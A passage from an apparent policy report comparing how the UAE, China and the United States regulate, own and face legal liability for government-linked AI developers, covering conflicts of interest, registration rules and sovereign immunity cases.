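Al Mubarak also chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, which advises the president on strategy, according to the Milken Institute's *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*. He therefore advises the head of state on policy while running one of MGX's founding partners.

The shareholdings are harder to confirm than the posts, because official pages name MGX's founding partners but not the size of their stakes. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an unofficial dossier that draws on an American regulatory filing, describes a chain of majority holdings from G42 to the company that manages MGX's funds. If the dossier is right, G42 controls that company. The filing includes a request that the regulator keep some ownership details confidential.

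These overlapping posts create a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, but how they affect decisions is unknown. Peng Xiao might leave the room when the council discusses a rule that would affect G42, though the official announcements do not mention any rule requiring it.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The UAE has no general AI law, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists none as forthcoming. The country's 2024 AI charter contains 12 ethical principles, but the law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as non-binding.

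A 2018 decree lets the federal government license innovative AI projects that would otherwise break existing rules. The decree does not define AI or innovation, so officials decide case by case, according to Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE*. The government could use this power to help its own developers, although there is no public sign that it has done so for Falcon or K2.

The main binding law that affects AI is the federal data protection law of 2021. Article 2 excludes government data and the government authorities that control or process personal data. The law would therefore not apply to a ministry that used citizens' files to train a model. The Technology Innovation Institute, as a government body, could probably claim the exemption, but G42, as a company, probably could not.

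Even companies have faced little risk of penalties under this law. The UAE Data Office had the power to investigate complaints, audit companies and fine them, as Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) explains. But the office never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). By June 2026, the government had not issued the detailed regulations needed to apply the law.

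That month, the prime minister merged the Data Office and two other bodies into a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Al Olama chairs the authority while remaining AI minister, so the regulator's head is a member of the government. The authority must set standards for AI and make federal bodies comply with them. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* says the authority must also increase the digital economy's share of GDP and run AI-powered data platforms for the government.

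The UAE's new Cabinet-level authority for AI, data and cybersecurity faces a conflict of obligation like the one at the EU's AI Office, but with a tighter deadline. In April 2026, the Cabinet set a target to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, within two years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* says the authority will have to speed up adoption while maintaining public trust. If the authority found a serious fault in one of these systems, fixing it could make the government miss its target.

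Enforcement is stronger in the country's two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, which have their own commercial laws. Each has a data protection commissioner, and Morgan Lewis reports that both commissioners have issued decisions and imposed sanctions. Since 2023, the Dubai zone has also had specific rules for autonomous systems that process personal data. But the commissioners have authority only within their zones, and the Technology Innovation Institute is based in Masdar City, outside both.

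The federal government can write strict digital rules when it wants to. A 2025 law on children's online safety lets authorities suspend or block services that violate it, according to Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark Child Digital Safety Law* (2026). The law covers digital platforms and internet providers, so it might apply to a chatbot that children use. It would be much less useful against a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

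### What would happen if a Falcon model were unsafe

If a new Falcon model could give usable help with making a chemical weapon, researchers abroad might discover the problem before any Emirati official did, because the institute has published the weights of most Falcon models. Researchers would have even more to work with if the model were from the K2 Horizon series, because MBZUAI also published the training data and code, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). This openness provides a check that classified American models lack.

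If the model ran only inside the government, the institute and the department using it might be the only ones to know about the fault. No Emirati law appears to require them to report it to a regulator.

| Body | Could it order a withdrawal? | To whom does it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology Research Council | Yes, as the institute's parent body | Abu Dhabi's government, under the ruler |
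| AI council | Probably, given its members' seniority | The ruler of Abu Dhabi |
| Federal AI and Data Authority | No published power over Abu Dhabi's own bodies | The Cabinet, led by the ruler of Dubai |
| Free-zone data commissioners | Only over personal data, within their zones | The authorities of each zone |
| EU AI Office | Yes, but only in the EU | The European Commission |

The first two answers in the table are inferences from the bodies' positions, because the government has not published a procedure for withdrawing a model. If these inferences are right, the Emirati bodies best able to stop Falcon share a superior with its developer, and Al Bannai would have a say in both. The federal authority has a different superior, but its duty to ensure compliance covers federal bodies, and the institute belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA at least has a clear power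 to enforce a data protection law.

The EU may have the clearest legal power over Falcon. The AI Act covers foreign providers, including public ones, that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The AI Office could therefore demand that the institute withdraw Falcon from that market, though it would struggle to collect a fine from another country's government. Neither the EU nor Abu Dhabi could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

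Withdrawing Falcon would cost the government little money, because most versions are free, but it would do more harm to the government's reputation. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao has argued the UAE could export intelligence instead of energy. A public admission that the country's best-known model was dangerous would damage that ambition, so officials might prefer to replace the model quietly.

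### MGX's shares in foreign AI companies

Abu Dhabi has much more money in other countries' models than in the sale of its own. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists four large investment rounds that MGX joined in the first five months of 2026:

- xAI's $20 billion round in January, before the company merged with SpaceX;
- Anthropic's $30 billion round in February, which MGX helped lead;
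- OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, which MGX also helped lead;
- Anthropic's $65 billion round in May.

These sums are for whole funding rounds, and MGX contributed an undisclosed part of each. It also holds shares in the data company Databricks and took part in the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, leaving MGX with a gain of about $20 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

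These investments distort the UAE's domestic rules less than their size suggests. The country has only about 11 million people, so a strict Emirati rule on chatbots would hardly affect the value of OpenAI or Anthropic. And because MGX has backed three rival developers, it has no obvious reason to want rules that favour one of them.

Government contracts are a more likely problem. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed several agreements with OpenAI on government services and education after Sheikh Khaled met Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The emirate is now OpenAI's customer as well as a shareholder through MGX. If tests showed that OpenAI's products were unsuitable for schools, officials would have to criticise a company that their own government had invested in and just hired. The OECD's guidelines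 warn against this combination of roles.

Sheikh Tahnoon's government and business roles also overlap in foreign policy. The UAE needs American permission to import the most advanced AI chips, and in March 2025 he met President Trump in Washington to discuss investment and technology. He attended as a senior official, but he also chaired G42, which wanted the chips, and MGX, which was investing in American AI companies. These American companies might support chip exports to a country that gives them capital and contracts. No public evidence shows that MGX's investments decided any export licence, and countries normally use their wealth as a bargaining tool.

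### The case for unified direction

The Emirati government's main argument for central control is speed. When Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced the federal authority, he promised a government that would decide faster and deliver better. The National's editorial *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) argues that advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce each other.

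The merger might also improve enforcement. Morgan Lewis argues that divided responsibilities had left it unclear who should enforce the UAE's data law, and that the merger creates the conditions for progress. The old Data Office was a separate body, but it never started work and so protected nobody. This is a reason to have one regulator for data and AI, but not a reason for the minister responsible for promoting AI to run it.

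Al Olama told CNBC in October 2026 that the UAE would not "press the brakes" on AI, according to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026). He described the country's rules as proactive but not restrictive. He also complained that AI companies call themselves "labs", which makes them sound like charities with no responsibilities, and said governments should hold them accountable. His complaint is awkward for the UAE because the Technology Innovation Institute really is a public research body and it is unclear who holds it accountable.

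### American export conditions as an outside check

Defenders of the Emirati system can also point to constraints from abroad. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE since 2023. G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement that included security commitments to the US and UAE governments. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

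The United States has a power over G42 that no Emirati regulator has shown. If G42 broke the conditions on its chip supply, American officials, who do not answer to Abu Dhabi's ruler, could refuse it more chips, which would hurt an AI company far more than most fines.

But the conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power away from China and other rivals. G42 could follow all of them and still release a model that gives dangerous medical advice in Arabic. The conditions also give the United States little control over Falcon models that the institute has already trained.

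The United States also has its own interests, and people in the UAE have no vote in its decisions. After Sheikh Tahnoon's 2025 visit, the White House announced that the UAE had committed to investing $1.4 trillion in America over ten years. An administration that wanted this money might overlook a minor breach, and a future one might loosen the conditions in exchange for help with an unrelated dispute.

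Modern Diplomacy groups MGX and the AI council with Indonesia's Danantara as examples of a state acting as both owner and regulator. It contrasts them with India, which gives developers grants and computing time without taking shares. *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), another editorial in Abu Dhabi's The National, calls for several countries to regulate AI together, which would at least put some of the rules beyond one government's control.

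The UAE's nuclear programme is a stronger argument against uniting developer and regulator. In 2009, the country accepted American conditions on nuclear technology, including a ban on enriching uranium at home, and created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants. A different state body, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, chaired by Al Mubarak, develops them. The separation is incomplete because the federal government appoints the regulator's board. But the UAE built its reactors under this arrangement, and a similar regulator for AI would not require Abu Dhabi to give up Falcon or MGX's shares.

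## Chinese regulation of state-owned and party-linked developers

China has far more AI developers than the UAE, and many more binding rules for them. Its best-known models come from private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the state owns some of their competitors and holds shares in others. The Communist Party, which directs the government, also has organisations inside both state-owned and private companies.

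### How the state and the party are tied to developers

China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, develops the Jiutian model. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of official registration records up to April 2025, describes Jiutian as the first foundation model from a company owned by the central government. By then, China Mobile had registered 41 generative AI tools, including code generators and a ringtone generator. Most other central state companies relied on partners. The oil company PetroChina, for example, built its Kunlun model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek.

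State-funded laboratories do more original work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, in Beijing, develops a foundation model called Zidong Taichu. Its joint venture with *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, has a model called Baize that can scan text, audio and video for material to censor. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 official filings up to November 2025, reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds general-purpose models.

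State investment funds have bought into several leading private developers. DeepSeek's first funding round raised $7 billion and closed in June 2026. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among the backers. The fund may have more influence than its money alone would buy. Other investors reportedly had to invest through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's chief executive, and received no votes. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* describes the national fund as the only exception, because it invested directly.

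Local governments also invest in AI developers. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, according to *China's Zhipu AI secures 140 million investment from Shanghai state funds* (Caixin Global, 2025). In May 2026, state funds from Beijing and Shanghai became shareholders of Moonshot AI, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). China Mobile also became a shareholder of Moonshot, which competes with China Mobile's own Jiutian.

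The state also holds special management shares in some private companies. In April 2021, three state bodies together took 1% of the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). One was a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The stake gave them one of the unit's three board seats.

ByteDance has a party committee. Under the party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full members must have a party organisation, and company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. Zhang Fuping has served as both ByteDance's party secretary and its editor-in-chief, so one person represented the party and oversaw content. Party organisations in private companies are supposed to guide the firm and see that it obeys the law, while those in state-owned companies have a leading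 role and take part in major decisions.

### The rules for services offered to the public

China's main AI rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), does not distinguish between state-owned and private providers. For a new chatbot, the process works roughly as follows:

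1. The provider trains its model on data from lawful sources, respects intellectual property and takes steps to prevent discrimination.
2. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities before launch.
3. Officials review the filing. Qian found that this usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model.
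4. After launch, the provider must stop illegal output, adjust the model to prevent more of it and report the problem.
5. If the provider breaks the rules, officials can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. Other laws allow fines.

An app that only calls someone else's filed model goes through a simpler local registration. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps or functions had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

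The lists generally show families of models, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 was much better at reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the lists whether officials examined a new version that had gained a dangerous ability.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a mandatory national standard for these labels. Some must be visible or audible to users, while others are hidden in the file's metadata so that platforms can detect them.

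The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and it raises the maximum fines for neglecting cybersecurity. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and other network operators up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000). A state telecom company probably runs critical infrastructure, so it could legally face a heavier fine than a private chatbot company. Both maximums are small for a large developer. The lower one is about 0.004% of what DeepSeek raised in June.

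Several newer rules address specific risks. In March 2026, regulators issued measures requiring organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Latham & Watkins reports that some work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and offer emotional interaction took effect on 15 July. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, which extends to AI agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were non-binding guidance.

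China still has no general AI law. In March 2026, its legislature promised only more research on one, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). By November, the government was preparing legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, does not include the text of the rules or a start date.

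### Models that the public cannot use

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption applies whatever the model's purpose, unlike the EU's military exemption, so a Chinese ministry qualifies as long as it keeps its model internal.

The measures would cover a city government's chatbot that answers residents' questions about pensions, but not a model that helps officials choose which pension claims to investigate for fraud, even though a mistake by the fraud model could cost someone their income. China's data protection law would still apply to the claimants' records, because it covers state bodies. But if a state body breaks that law, the usual remedy is an order to correct the problem and discipline for the officials responsible, rather than a fine.

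Guidelines from October 2025 partly fill this gap. Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which it issued with the state planning commission, tell government departments to:

- use only models that have completed the CAC filing for general tasks, such as answering questions or drafting documents;
- test a model's algorithms, output and vulnerabilities before launch;
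- warn users about a model's limits and label its output;
- treat AI as an aid to staff, with content checks on services for the public.

County governments should generally use the systems of the level above instead of building their own. This could improve safety, since a county is unlikely to have many people who can test a language model, but one faulty model could then affect a whole province.

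The guidelines are looser for specialised work. Departments may train their own models on specialised data for "assisted law enforcement" and for predicting market risks. The filing requirement applies to general tasks, so it gives less protection to someone whom a police model wrongly links to a crime than to someone who asks a chatbot for opening hours. The guidelines are, by their own description, a "basic reference" and set no penalties.

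Classified systems follow the requirements of the national secrecy authority, whose main job is to prevent leaks. Qian notes that the registry does not cover non-public military research. The armed forces may have strict testing rules, but the civilian records would not show them. If the army downloaded an open model from DeepSeek and retrained it to analyse intelligence, DeepSeek's filing would cover its public chatbot but not the army's version.

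The March 2026 ethics measures could reach further because they apply to organisations doing risky AI work, not just those offering a public service. They rely first on a committee the organisation sets up itself, so a state laboratory would usually review its own project first.

### The Cyberspace Administration as regulator and sponsor

The CAC is both a government regulator and a party office. Its party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists as a principal drafter of the law. The CAC, which also sponsors at least one model, therefore helps write the law, issues detailed rules under it and enforces them.

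In May 2024, a research institute under the CAC launched a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping Thought, the political doctrine of China's leader. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports that the training material came from seven databases. The CAC supplied six, mostly about information technology, and the seventh contained the doctrine. Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* reports that the model was closed and still in internal testing at the time.

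The interim measures did not apply to the chatbot while it was internal. If the institute opened it to the public, the CAC would have to review the security assessment of its own institute's product. Officials would have a strong reason to demand a correction if the chatbot gave wrong answers about Xi's doctrine, but they might be less willing to publicise a data leak, because it would embarrass the agency that sets data protection rules for others. The CAC does not appear to have announced a public release, so this conflict may never have arisen.

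The CAC's shareholdings create a more lasting conflict of interest. According to SCMP's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner*, the CAC and the finance ministry oversee the China Internet Investment Fund, whose money comes from state-owned banks and companies. The fund lists AI among its priorities.

The CAC seems to have bought some of its shares to regulate companies, whereas the OECD's concern is that a state's interests as an owner will distort its regulation. In January 2023, an entity under the CAC's fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which also gained a new board member. People involved told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control of content on Alibaba's video service and web browser, NZ Herald reports. The stake matters more as a private channel for dealing with problems than as an investment, and a regulator that can settle a matter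 through the board has less need to publish a penalty.

### Whether state-linked developers get gentler treatment

Chinese authorities publish a lot of data on AI, but very little of it separates state-owned companies from private ones.

| Record | Figures | Split by ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered generative AI tools, to April 2025 | 3,739, of which about 834 have state links | Only by Trivium's estimate |
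| National filings, to end of 2025 | 748 services | Not in the official total |
| Campaign against harmful AI content, 2026 | 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalised | No |
| Labelling case, April 2026 | Three ByteDance products | One private company; penalties undisclosed |

Trivium estimates that 22% of tools have state links. It counts a company as state-linked if a state fund holds even a small minority share, but it classifies Huawei and ByteDance as private. The figure is approximate because Trivium relied on bulk searches of state databases and checked only a sample of the results.

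The larger problem is that the registry lists only approvals, so nobody can calculate approval rates from it. If state-linked organisations had submitted 1,000 tools and private companies 3,500, officials would have approved about 83% of each group. If private companies had instead submitted 5,810, their approval rate would have been only 50%, but the published list would be the same. The entries also give an approval date but no submission date, so nobody can use them to check whether state companies wait less.

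Officials have had room to favour some applicants. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reported in 2024 that, according to Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing. Local governments also have a reason to want approvals. Qian found that dozens of cities pay one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, and many cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. Since providers file through local internet regulators, a city may both reward a filing and help review it. That could lead to lenient reviews for private companies as well as state ones.

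The CAC's published penalties show that it does act against large companies. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image generator Dreamina over missing labels. All three are ByteDance products, so the special management share did not prevent the case. According to Reuters, the CAC said it had warned and penalised those responsible but gave no details, so it is impossible to tell whether it was strict.

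The case is also weak evidence about state companies. If the CAC had picked three registered tools at random, all three would have come from private developers about 47% of the time. Private companies also run most of the popular consumer apps, where missing labels do the most harm. The CAC published another batch of labelling cases in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, but there appears to be no public record of a penalty against a state-owned company over its own AI model.

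Other industries offer some evidence that regulators are lenient toward state-owned firms. In *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (2003), Hua Wang and colleagues found that private Chinese factories had less power than state-owned ones to bargain with local officials over pollution charges. Konisky and Teodoro similarly found that public polluters in the United States received lighter fines than private ones. Wang's team also found that factories had less bargaining power when their pollution drew complaints. An internal government model would draw few complaints, because most people would not know it existed.

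Competition law provides a rough comparison of how China treats state-owned and private companies. In 2011, the state planning commission investigated whether China Telecom and China Unicom, both state-owned, had abused their power over broadband. The companies promised to lower prices and improve their networks, and the commission never announced a fine. In 2021, another regulator fined Alibaba, a private company, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Different agencies handled the two cases, and enforcement became much stricter in between.

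State ownership does not guarantee protection from the CAC. In 2023, the CAC fined CNKI, an academic database whose parent belongs to the state-owned nuclear group, 50 million yuan for mishandling personal data. The year before, it fined the private ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan. Most of this difference comes from the companies' sizes, because CNKI's fine was about 3% of its 2021 sales and Didi's was a little over 4%. Didi's violations were also more extensive, and two cases cannot establish a pattern.

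### Stricter control or political protection

The shortage of public penalties might mean that the party controls state developers more tightly than private ones, through channels that outsiders cannot see. The party's personnel department appoints the heads of the largest central state companies, including the three telecom companies. A manager whose model embarrassed the leadership could lose their career without the CAC opening a case. The party's shareholdings also fit this explanation, since it bought a board seat at ByteDance but already had a say in choosing China Mobile's management.

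Close control makes a model safer only if the people in control prioritize safety. In February 2025, Premier Li Qiang urged central state companies to invest heavily in AI and experiment with it, according to Trivium. A manager who delays a model for more testing may disappoint the same superiors who would punish an accident. No published record shows how those superiors weigh delays against the risk of accidents.

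The other explanation is that the system does more to control political content than to protect public safety. The 2023 measures support this view, since their list of duties begins with socialist values and they require a security assessment when a service could influence opinion or mobilise people, rather than when it could help someone make a weapon. A state laboratory could train a model with dangerous knowledge of biology without ever filing it, as long as the public could not use it.

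There is some evidence that the political rules affect models. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes a November 2025 experiment by the research group Gazzetta, in which DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did but suppressed more of it. The experiment did not compare private Chinese models with state-owned ones, so it cannot show which follow the party line more closely.

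Newer measures are evidence against a purely political explanation of Chinese AI regulation. According to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), the 2026 campaign also targeted impersonation and material harmful to children. The government guidelines call for checks against "hallucinations", a model's confident false statements, and the rules on human-like chatbots address emotional interaction. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees the 2026 rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a move towards more detailed, risk-based regulation.

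Both explanations may be partly right. The party clearly has more ways to direct a state telecom company than a private start-up, and its most developed AI rules so far focus on what the public can read and hear. The evidence for political priorities is stronger because it comes from the text of the rules, whereas stricter safety control of state developers is mostly inferred from who appoints their managers.

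The planned life-cycle standards could change this balance. AiSeek reports that they partly address the risk of AI escaping human control, which can arise before a model has any public users. If the standards apply to laboratories and ministries as well as public services, regulators will have to examine state models they can now ignore.

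## Liability for harm from government-built AI

When a regulator cannot or will not examine a state's model, people harmed by the model may still be able to sue the developer. They do not need the regulator's permission, and a court can order the developer to hand over test records that outsiders would not otherwise see. Lawsuits can therefore act as a check on a state developer even if its regulator has a conflict of interest.

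The main obstacle to liability is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, in its own courts or in another country's. Most democracies have consented to some claims, but with exceptions that could cover much AI work.

Suppose a worker in a small metal workshop asks a chatbot how to clean a tank. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can use two cleaning products together, and the gas they release permanently damages her lungs. Her legal options depend on who developed the model.

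If a private American company developed the model, the worker can sue for negligence by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. She can also try product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. The worker might lose, but immunity would not stop a court from hearing her case.

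Liability also affects how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose better testing would cost $3 million and prevent ten injuries like hers, each costing $1 million. A developer that expected to pay for all ten would save $7 million by testing. If it expected to pay for only one in five, or $2 million in total, it would save money by skipping the tests. A fully immune developer would have no financial reason to test, although it might still do so to protect the public or its reputation.

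### The Federal Tort Claims Act

Until 1946, an American injured by a federal employee could usually get compensation only if Congress passed a law for that one person. Congress considered more than 1,700 of these private bills in 1939 and 1940 and passed over 300, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023). Critics complained that the outcome depended on political favouritism.

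The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for torts, which are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, such as injuring someone through careless driving. The government is liable if an employee's negligence at work causes an injury for which a private person would have to pay under state law. The claimant cannot sue the employee personally and must give the agency a chance to settle before suing the government. A judge decides the case without a jury. A standing Treasury fund pays successful claims, so a careless agency may not lose any of its own budget.

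The worker would face several limits that do not apply to claims against a private company:

- She would have to prove negligence. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from military planes' sonic booms, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.
- The government is immune from claims of misrepresentation, including careless false statements. Its lawyers could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is one. Courts have mostly applied this exception to financial losses, so the argument might fail for a lung injury.
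- The government is immune from claims for injuries suffered abroad, even if the negligence happened in the United States. If a federal agency published a faulty open model, a worker in Ohio might have a claim under the Act, but a worker in Ireland would not.
- The government does not have to pay for the mistakes of independent contractors, so she would have to sue the contractor.

### Discretionary decisions

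The Act's broadest exception protects "discretionary" functions. The government has used it to defeat claims about radiation, asbestos, the herbicide Agent Orange and HIV. Courts apply a two-step test from two Supreme Court cases, *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991):

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a federal law, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the exception does not apply.
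2. Was it the kind of choice that could involve public policy, such as weighing safety against cost? If so, the government is immune, even if the employee chose negligently.

At the second step, if the rules allow the employee a choice, courts presume that it was a policy choice, and the claimant has to show otherwise. The employee does not need to have thought about policy.

In *Berkovitz*, a child caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the manufacturer without first receiving the test data required by federal rules. Officials had no discretion to skip this step, so the exception did not bar the claim. Simple carelessness can also fall outside the exception. The exception would not cover an inspector who took a smoking break instead of checking a dangerous machine, and it did not cover a naval base whose shop sold mouldy food.

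An agency that spent its testing budget on cyberattack risks instead of chemical safety would probably be immune from the worker's claim, because it had chosen between competing public goals. She would have a better case if an engineer had forgotten to switch on a finished safety filter. Her case would be strongest if the agency had skipped a test that a federal rule specifically required.

Detailed safety rules therefore help injured people as well as regulators. If the White House budget office's testing rules for high-impact AI were specific enough, they could help a claimant at the first step, but a general instruction to make AI reliable probably could not. When President Trump replaced the Biden administration's minimum practices for national security AI with broader principles, he may also have made it harder to sue over that AI.

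The Supreme Court recently had a chance to narrow the exception in a case about a 2017 FBI raid. Agents looking for suspected gang members raided the wrong house near Atlanta, set off a flash-bang grenade and held a family at gunpoint. An appeals court rejected the family's negligence claims because the agents had discretion over how to prepare. It held that their other claims were barred by the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law.

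In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously revived the case. It held that the Supremacy Clause gives the government no defence under the Act, but left the appeals court to decide whether the agents' mistake was discretionary. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, doubted that the exception was meant to protect such a mistake.

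The Institute for Justice (2025), which represents the family, argues that most courts now use the exception to protect almost any choice an official makes. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet, but if it agrees, people will find it easier to sue over ordinary engineering mistakes in government AI.

### Soldiers, contractors and secrets

The government has extra protection from liability for military AI. The Act exempts combatant activities in wartime, and under *Feres v. United States* (1950) members of the armed forces cannot sue over injuries connected with their service. In *Feres*, the Supreme Court rejected claims including one from a soldier whose army surgeon had allegedly left a towel in his stomach. If the worker were a soldier cleaning equipment on an American base, she would probably have no claim over advice from an army chatbot, even in peacetime.

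Private contractors can share some of the government's protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

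The Court limited this defence in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a former soldier, had sued the contractor Fluor over a suicide bombing by one of its employees at an American base in Afghanistan. He alleged that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as the military required. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) explains that the Court voted six to three to allow the suit, because *Boyle* protects conduct that the government directed, and Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. The dissenters feared that such cases would expose sensitive information and make judges examine military decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to rethink their risks and prices.

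An AI company could use the *Boyle* defense if the army had ordered it to remove a safety filter and the missing filter caused the harm. It would have more trouble using the defense for an ordinary wrong answer, because a government cannot specify every sentence a language model will write the way it can specify how a hatch should open.

If a US national laboratory had built the chatbot, the worker would first have to find out who made the mistake. Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories, so she could usually sue the operator under state law. The Tenth Circuit supported such claims in *McKay v. United States* (1983), ruling that the government and two contractors could be liable under state law for radioactive contamination near Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado. If the Energy Department had ordered chemical tests that the operator then skipped, the Hencely ruling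 would also help her. The department generally reimburses operators for many legal costs under its contracts, so taxpayers might still pay. If the department's own staff had made the mistake, she would have to sue the United States and face all the limits of the Federal Tort Claims Act.

Secrecy could defeat either claim. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a tort case over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report, the Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without requiring a judge to read the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.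 If a classified model injured someone, its test results might be the only proof of negligence, and the government, as the defendant, would decide whether to claim the privilege.

### Nuclear fallout

Between 1951 and 1962, the United States detonated more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over about 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on fallout. A federal district judge in Utah chose 24 of the claims as test cases and ruled for the victims in nine of them in *Allen v. United States* (1984). He described the case as ultimately about who should fairly bear the cost.

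The trial judge had found serious faults in the safety programme. Officials monitored people at random instead of individually, and they chose not to test milk for fear of alarming the public. But an appeals court overturned all nine awards. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), Judge Logan wrote that the government probably could have planned better, but that this was not enough to make it liable. Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission a general duty to protect health and left it to decide how, and the victims could not show that anyone had broken a specific rule.

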